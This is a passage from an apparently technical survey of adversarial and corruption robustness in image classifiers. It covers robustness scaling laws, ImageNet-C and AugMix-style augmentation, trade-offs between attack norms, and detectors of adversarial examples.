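The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

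### How far to trust the extrapolations

The law works well for short extrapolations. It accurately predicted the loss for two levels of data quality that the researchers had left out when fitting it, and the training settings chosen with it beat the previous record.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is much less certain. The fitted runs range from about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the paper's formula, a factor of roughly a thousand. The estimate extends the curve by another factor of four billion beyond the largest run.

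The plateau also depends on the chosen formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a plain power law, which has no term $E$ and therefore no plateau. For one of their data sets, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, while the formula above has a floor of 0.56. For perfect data, the formula above has a floor of 0.48 and a third formula has one of 0.52, so of these two only the formula above would allow a loss of 0.50, and reaching it would take a lot of compute. All the runs used one family of networks and one training method, and a better design could move the whole curve.

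*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across many image models, the success rate of random changes, masks and similar distortions fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the rate would reach zero at about 35 billion weights and then become negative. It also can't be compared directly with Bartoldson's trend, because the distortions did not include gradient attacks.

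A more convincing check is to fit the trend without the largest model and then predict that model's result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for text classifiers, estimating how much computation adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. The 95% prediction interval from the smaller models contained the largest model's result. This supports extrapolating by one model size, which is a far smaller step than extrapolating to $10^{30}$.

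### When the attack changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau they predicted occurs because attacks sometimes alter a picture so much that its original label is no longer right. Even a perfect classifier would count as wrong on those pictures.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that the team's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

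By a stricter count, only 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid pictures showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

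The study is small, and its labellers knew what it was about. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the distortion did not cause all of their errors. The human figure may match the predicted plateau only by coincidence, since the pictures came from attacks on one network, and attacks on a more robust one would produce different pictures. Still, the invalid examples are good evidence that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the label on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so a score of 100% on this test is probably not a sensible goal.

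### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026. The table compares RobustBench's top entries with Huang and colleagues' best results from the same year.

| Data set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust accuracy on RobustBench | Clean accuracy of that network | Best of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 72.03% |
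| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 56.42% |

The newest entry Bunzel found in the ranking is from 2024. Huang's figures are lower, but they come from smaller networks and are meant to show the effect of the added features. The ImageNet figure looks high next to CIFAR-100's partly because the attacker's perturbations can be only half as large.

All three RobustBench leaders use MeanSparse, a component that developers add after adversarial training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same design as Bartoldson's best network and scores 1.6 points more. An AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for a network with an added component like this than for one with only adversarial training, so the 1.6-point gain is less certain than the 73.7% that Bartoldson's network scores.

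### Are the classes still too large?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why even the best networks are still easy to attack. They consider the set of all possible pictures that a network classifies as, say, "cat" with a probability above 0.9. For people, the equivalent set contains only pictures of cats, but for an ordinary network it also contains a vast number of pictures that look like pure noise.

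To explore the set, they start from random noise, follow the gradient until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9, and repeat this many times. They then measure in how many directions the resulting pictures vary, using the participation ratio

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

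Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a ratio of about 10, while an ordinary network's classes have a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so an attacker needs only a small change to move a photograph of a dog into the set.

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower ratios. Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, but the most robust ones still had ratios of around 250. For a few classes with especially low ratios, such as horse and deer, the search from random noise ended in recognisable animals, but for most other classes it still ended in noise.

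The correlation does not show that large sets cause the weakness. An ordinary network reaches the 0.9 threshold after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the final pictures vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. The ratio therefore partly measures how easily gradients can change the network's output. The threshold also favours robust networks. They typically give the right label a probability of only 60–70% on real test pictures, so far fewer pictures of any kind will pass.

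## Does resistance to one kind of distortion carry over to others?

Resistance to one kind of distortion usually carries over to similar-looking distortions, but often not to others. Training on Gaussian noise helps a classifier with other kinds of noise but makes it worse on foggy images. One network trained on 24 kinds of rotation, noise, blur and weather still misclassified every image under a small $\ell_\infty$ attack. Training on a mixture of distortions protects more broadly than training on any single one, but it still leaves gaps.

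### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C is the standard test of robustness to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the CIFAR test pictures.

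Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen corruption errors. Suppose that, averaged over the severities, a network gets 45% of foggy pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 75% wrong. The network's corruption error for fog is then 60%, meaning it makes 60% as many errors as AlexNet.

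ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7% when trained only on clean photographs. Its error rate on clean pictures is 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it improved on AlexNet less for corrupted pictures than for clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error rates on corrupted pictures before comparing them. By that measure, ResNet-50 is slightly less robust than AlexNet.

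They discourage training on the fifteen corruptions themselves, because the test should show how a network copes with distortions it has not met before.

### Learning one noise and failing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared how well networks and people recognise distorted photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on most distortions, but those trained on a particular distortion beat people on it by a wide margin.

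In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training a network on one distortion hardly improved its accuracy on another. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. They then trained networks on eight conditions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was only 11–14%, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

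A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 found much better generalisation. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on every available CIFAR-10-C corruption except the one they tested. With impulse noise left out, accuracy on it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training. However, the training mixture still contained two similar corruptions, shot and speckle noise, at the same severity. Leaving out one corruption is a weak test of generalisation if similar ones remain in the mixture. The test used by Geirhos and colleagues was also harsher, because they added uniform noise to greyscale images whose contrast they had cut to 30%.

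### How AugMix works

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is meant to prepare a network for unknown corruptions by training it on a wide variety of mild distortions. Each training picture is processed as follows.

1. Draw three random chains of operations. Each chain has one to three operations, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and each operation has a random strength.
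2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the picture.
3. Blend the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the outcome with the original picture in a random proportion.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second distorted picture.
6. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three pictures.

A long chain of operations can wreck a picture. Blending several short chains with the original gives variety without moving so far from it.

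The loss in step 6 is $L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the three predictions. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's lists of probabilities and $M$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big).$$

For example, if there are two classes and the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on the three pictures, the average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.11. The divergence would be zero if the network gave the same probabilities for all three.

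Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix operations that overlap with the test distortions, including changes of contrast, colour and brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix still cut the average error rate of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on undistorted images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%.

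They also tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C with a wide residual network. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random operations alone lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 14.7%. Random operations with blending but no consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the random operations, with smaller contributions from the blending and the consistency term.

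### Fine detail and broad shading

Yin and colleagues explain many of the successes and failures by frequency. A picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shading and high frequencies carry fine detail such as texture and sharp edges. Most of the content of natural photographs is in the low frequencies.

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the weak fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on detail and more on broad shading. This helps against noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect detail, but it hurts in fog or low contrast, which mainly affect shading. Adversarial training has a similar effect.

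The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. They removed the contrast and brightness changes from AutoAugment because CIFAR-10-C tests both.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
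| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all fifteen | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Whether a method "improves corruption robustness" can depend on the score used. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by nearly four points, but its mCE was 108%, worse than the ordinary network's 100%. The mCE here divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error instead of AlexNet's, so it heavily penalises losses on easy corruptions. On brightness, for instance, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.6.

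More direct tests support the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed $\ell_2$ length within a chosen frequency band. In the lowest band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either the network trained on noise or the one trained on attacks, but in the high bands those two did far better.

Training on noise that matches a distortion's frequencies doesn't always protect against that distortion, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same strength as fog at each frequency, and its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but can't ignore the shading that makes up most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the statistics of natural pictures.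 Real fog also has structure that random noise at the same frequencies lacks.

### Augmentations help most when they resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that an augmentation works best on corruptions that resemble it, even when the code for the two has nothing in common. For example, blending shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. AugMix does this, so leaving blur out of its list of operations does not make blur entirely new to the network.

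To measure resemblance, they ran clean and distorted pictures through an ordinary network and compared its internal features just before the final layer. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$, a distortion $t$ has the average effect

$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the smallest distance from any sampled augmentation to the corruption's average effect:

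$$d = \min_{a} \big\| g(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[g(c)] \big\|_2.$$

The minimum distance between the training distortions and a test distortion matters because a few similar training examples are enough to make a network resist the test distortion. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

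They tested the idea on 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between pictures that the features represent it poorly.

This suggests that part of the progress on ImageNet-C comes from augmentations that resemble the test's corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. They chose the ten without looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, not scaled relative to AlexNet's.

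| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crops and mirror images | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian each improve results on ImageNet-C by about nine points. On the new set of distortions, AugMix keeps 5.3 points of its gain, but Patch Gaussian keeps only 1.1. The new set being harder doesn't fully explain these smaller gains, because five other networks that owed little of their robustness to augmentation showed no consistent drop on it.

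Even the average over the new corruptions hides large differences. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points, but on "inverse sparkles" by only about two. Mintun and colleagues compare the list of corruptions to a tiny data set and recommend holding out some types of corruption for a final test, as researchers already do with images.

### From attacks to corruptions and back

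Adversarial training reduces average corruption error only slightly. In the AugMix experiments on four network designs, it lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 27.2% but raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. Corruptions added about 10 points to the error of adversarially trained networks, compared with nearly 24 points for ordinary networks.

Combining adversarial training with augmentation can also undo most of the benefit of augmentation. On CIFAR-100-C, *AugMax* reports that an 18-layer network reached 48.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 47.7% with PGD training and 62.7% with AugMix. Training on both AugMix and PGD images gave 51.4%, which preserves only about a fifth of AugMix's gain over ordinary training.

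Adversarial training makes predictions steadier under small, harmless changes. Hendrycks and colleagues showed networks short videos of a picture that gradually became brighter, tilted or blurred, and counted how often the predicted label changed between neighbouring frames. On CIFAR-10, the label changed 4.3% of the time after ordinary training, 2.2% after adversarial training and 1.6% after AugMix. A steady prediction can still be wrong, so this measure doesn't replace accuracy.

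Training on Gaussian noise gives some protection against gradient attacks, as the earlier results showed, but training on rotations, blur and weather can give none. The clearest evidence comes from a 2021 study of physical transformations, which also tested a different kind of attacker.

### Random transformations against attacks built from them

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, built attacks from 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, noise, blur, photometric changes (brightness and contrast) and weather. The attacker is limited to one transformation, such as rotation, and tries 50 random settings within a fixed range, keeping the one that harms the classifier most. Gradient attacks worked badly because the loss rises and falls many times as the setting changes.

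An ImageNet network trained without augmentation averaged 21.4% accuracy across the 24 attacks. Sehwag and colleagues trained another network by applying one randomly chosen transformation to each picture at a random setting, without searching for the worst case. Average accuracy under attack rose to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, training on the worst of ten random settings did no better than training on one random setting and took about six times as much computation.

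Random training works here because the attacker has so few choices. A rotation has one adjustable number, the angle, so random training soon covers the whole range. Random training is weak against $\ell_\infty$ attacks because the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers, far too many for random sampling to cover.

The 50.0% figure somewhat overstates the strength of the defence because it is an average over separate attacks. An attacker who could pick the worst of all 24 transformations for each picture would do more damage. The ordinary network was also trained without the usual random crops and mirror images, so the improvement is probably larger than it would be against a standard baseline.

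Resistance to one transformation carried over mainly to similar ones. On ImageNet, training on one transformation raised accuracy against others in the same group by 6 to 20 points, depending on the group. It lowered accuracy against transformations from other groups by an average of 0.25 points. Training on noise, for example, lowered accuracy against photometric attacks by 4 points.

On the ten-class version, the network trained on all 24 transformations had 0% accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 2/255. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the training mixture raised accuracy against them to 64% and lowered accuracy on the physical transformations by only 1 to 5 points. Broad random augmentation was therefore no substitute for adversarial training, but one network could be trained with both.

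### From one norm to another

Training against one norm gives only limited protection against another. For example, a common $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 steps, a larger change than any in the images used for $\ell_\infty$ training.

The difference is even clearer with the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an $\ell_1$ size of about 96. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 10 has only about a tenth of that total, but can switch ten colour values from darkest to brightest.

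Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, took ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested them against attacks in several norms. On average, accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the most harmful norm than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and 12.3 points lower when averaged over the norms. The $\ell_1$ attacks were consistently the most harmful.

The size of this drop depends on the budgets, because there is no natural way to match a budget in one norm to a budget in another. Talluri used $\ell_1$ budgets from 1 to 10 and $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.1 to 2, and larger ones would have given larger drops. The test also used only one $\ell_1$ attack, and a stronger one might have found more errors. The figures clearly show that a high $\ell_\infty$ ranking does not establish general robustness, but they are less useful for measuring how far the models fall short of it.

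### Why resistance to two attacks can conflict

A network may fail under a second attack because it wasn't trained on that attack, but training on both cannot always fix this. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks in a simple classification problem.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

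$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but together they are informative. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, $\eta$ is about 0.036. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_0$ is right 95% of the time, while one that uses the sign of the weak features' sum is right 97.7% of the time.

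Suppose the attacker has either an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, about 0.072, or an $\ell_1$ budget of 2. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot change the sign of $x_0$, but can shift every weak feature by 0.072. This moves the average sum for class +1 from 111 to −111, and the second classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%. The $\ell_1$ attacker can use the whole budget to reverse $x_0$ whenever it points to the correct class, which reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 0%. The same budget can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2, so the second classifier's accuracy barely changes.

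| Classifier uses | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

Combining the features differently cannot avoid this conflict. The $\ell_1$ attacker can take inputs from class +1 and reverse the strong feature in all of them, including those where it is already wrong. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can take inputs from class −1 and raise every weak feature by $2\eta$. In both cases the strong feature now usually points to −1 and the weak ones lean towards +1, with exactly the same probabilities. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, so its error rates on them add up to 100%. The same holds with the classes exchanged. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

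Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift of up to three pixels each way can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but then the $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeds.

Real photographs are far more complex than this problem, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that such results don't prove that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The conflict was smaller in their experiments, where networks trained on several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on a single attack.

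The conflict was worse on MNIST's handwritten digits. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks was only 52% accurate when the test included attacks that don't use gradients. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had caused it to mask its gradients in the other two norms, so the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks used in training produced few errors for training to correct. This is an exception to the rule that training on strong attacks avoids gradient masking.

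### Training against several distortions at once

The most direct remedy is to run several attacks on each training picture. Tramèr and Boneh compare two ways to train on the resulting versions. The "max" strategy uses only the version with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy uses all of them and averages their losses. If three attacks produce losses of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the developer minimises 1.2 under "max" and 0.8 under "avg". The max strategy matches an attacker who can choose the best method for each picture. Both strategies run every attack at every training step, so the computation grows with the number of attacks.

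Each attack used in training also has to be strong and fast. PGD is slow for $\ell_1$ budgets, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes only the colour values with the largest gradients at each step. A system that combines two networks, each robust to one attack, may resist neither attack.

An attacker can also mix methods, for example by using half the $\ell_\infty$ budget and half the allowed rotation. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two norms never does more damage than the more harmful attack at full strength, because the damage from each part shrinks in proportion to its budget. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations can do more damage than either alone, and Tramèr and Boneh also observed this in trained networks, so a network that resists each attack separately may still fail when they are combined.

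AugMax draws chains of operations at random, as AugMix does, but uses gradients to find the blending weights that raise the network's loss most. The search covers only a few numbers per picture, so training on ImageNet takes about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, compared with about ten times as long for ordinary adversarial training. The network also has a modified normalisation layer, because the harder pictures vary more.

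On CIFAR-10-C, ResNeXt29 reached 71.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 89.1% with AugMix and 92.1% with AugMax. The gain over AugMix was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where AugMax raised an 18-layer network's accuracy from 34.6% to 35.0%. Some of the benefit comes from modified normalisation layers. With a wide network on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix scored 89.0% with standard layers and 89.7% with the modified ones, and AugMax scored 90.7%.

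A more aggressive search, in which the attacker chose the strengths of the operations as well as the blending weights, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100-C to 38.7%, well below the 48.5% of ordinary training. Searching for the worst case can remove the variety that random choice preserves.

Another approach is to replace the norms with a measure of visual similarity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) lists several candidates, including DreamSim, which compares pictures using the internal features of a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity. Such a measure could treat a two-pixel shift as small, which the norms don't. But because DreamSim relies on a neural network, an attacker might find changes that it rates as small but people find obvious.

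### Attacks that training did not include

AugMix and AugMax give some protection against an attack that chooses the worst of ten rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack was 30.3% with ordinary training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. Neither method trains on the attack itself, but both include rotations and shifts among their random operations, so this is another case of transfer to a similar distortion.

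Broader tests give worse results. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' accuracy under the worst of the attacks was below random guessing, even where their average over the attacks had improved. A better average can therefore hide a complete failure, although the worst case depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks are.

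### Which training helped against which test

All figures in this table are accuracies. They come from different networks and data sets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Training | Test | Ordinary training | This training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Shot noise, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 92.3% | Yin and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | Fog, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 71.9% | Yin and colleagues |
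| Eight conditions, without one noise | The missing noise, 16 ImageNet categories | – | 11–14% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10-C | 71.0% | 87.5% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| AugMix | New, dissimilar corruptions, ImageNet | 42.3% | 47.6% | Mintun and colleagues |
| Patch Gaussian | New, dissimilar corruptions, ImageNet | 42.3% | 43.4% | Mintun and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10-C | 71.0% | 72.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
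| Adversarial training | CIFAR-100-C | 48.5% | 47.7% | *AugMax* |
| AugMix | Worst of ten rotations and shifts, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 54.3% | *AugMax* |
| AugMax | Worst of ten rotations and shifts, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 63.2% | *AugMax* |
| 24 random transformations | Attacks built from the same 24, ImageNet | 21.4% | 50.0% | Sehwag and colleagues |
| 24 random transformations | $\ell_\infty$ attack at 2/255, ten ImageNet classes | – | 0% | Sehwag and colleagues |

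## Can a model learn to detect distorted inputs instead?

A model can learn to recognise attacks like those it trained on, but an attacker who knows about the detector can usually get past it. In 2017 two researchers evaded ten published detectors, including some that had caught 95% or more of ordinary attacks. A later theorem helps to explain these failures by showing that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting changes of a given size is as hard as correctly classifying pictures with changes half that size.

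Detection looks easier than robust classification because the model only has to reject the distorted input, not find its correct label. The system can then fall back on a safer action. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects a suspicious input.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A detector gives every input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacked inputs it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC is 50% for random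 guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

The AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

Low false positive rates matter because attacks are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, the share of alarms that are correct is

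$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one input in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks but also rejects 49,950 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. At a false positive rate of 1%, the figure is still only about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, which is what many papers use, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

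Comparing a detector with an ordinary classifier requires a single score for the whole system. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines robust accuracy with rejection as the share of pictures for which the system labels the clean picture correctly and, for every allowed change, either gives the correct label or rejects the changed picture. Rejecting a clean picture counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

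### Training on attacks with a new label

In the most direct design, the developer trains on attacked pictures, as in adversarial training, but labels them "adversarial" instead of copying the original label. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) did this for handwritten digits in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*.

1. Train an ordinary network on the ten digits.
2. Attack that network on every training picture.
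3. Put all the attacked pictures in an eleventh class.
4. Train a new network on batches that are two thirds clean and one third attacked.

The new network put at least 99.7% of FGSM examples in the eleventh class, but only 0.5% of clean digits. It caught 84% of examples from the saliency map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Detection depended on which attack produced the training examples. A network trained only on saliency map examples caught 97% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.275, while one trained only on FGSM examples caught fewer than 10% of saliency map examples.

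In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to one of a classifier's middle layers. They froze the classifier's weights, attacked every CIFAR-10 training picture, and trained the second network to use the classifier's internal features to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. On test sets with equal numbers of both, the second network was right more than 90% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

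Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who can calculate gradients through both networks. At each step, this attacker moves the picture by

$$\alpha \big[ (1-\sigma)\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L_{\text{cls}} + \sigma\, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L_{\text{det}} \big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss, $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss when the right answer is "attacked", and $\sigma$ divides the effort between them. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a budget of just one brightness step, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attacker, with a fresh attack for each batch. Its accuracy stayed above 70% at every $\sigma$. That shows that adversarial training helps detectors too, but guessing would score 50% on this test, and a detector that is wrong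 about 30% of clean pictures would be useless when attacks are rare.

### Measuring how unusual an input looks inside the network

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues built a detector that combines two measurements. They assumed that the network represents attacked pictures differently from real ones, even if people can't see the difference.

For the density measurement, they run the picture through the network and take the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ from the last hidden layer. If the network predicts "cat", they compare this list with those of all the training cats:

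$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in \text{cats}} \exp\!\left( -\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right).$$

A low total means the picture is far from every known cat. To measure uncertainty, they run the picture through the network 50 times, switching off random parts each time (a technique called dropout), and calculate how much the predicted probabilities vary. If all 50 runs give the same probabilities, the uncertainty is zero. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked pictures then combines the two measurements into one score.

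Uncertainty and density help detect different attacks. An attack that continues long after the network has changed its answer makes the wrong prediction very stable. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of such examples had higher uncertainty than the original picture, but 99% had lower density. A detector combining both measurements reached an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The test was harder than most because Feinman and colleagues included pictures with random noise of about the same size as the attacks, and counted flagging one of these as a false alarm.

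### Comparing predictions before and after a mild distortion

Feature squeezing needs no attacked pictures to set its threshold and leaves the classifier as it is. It rests on the idea that a mild distortion hardly affects the prediction for a clean picture but often undoes an attack. Xu and colleagues use it like this:

1. Classify the picture as it is.
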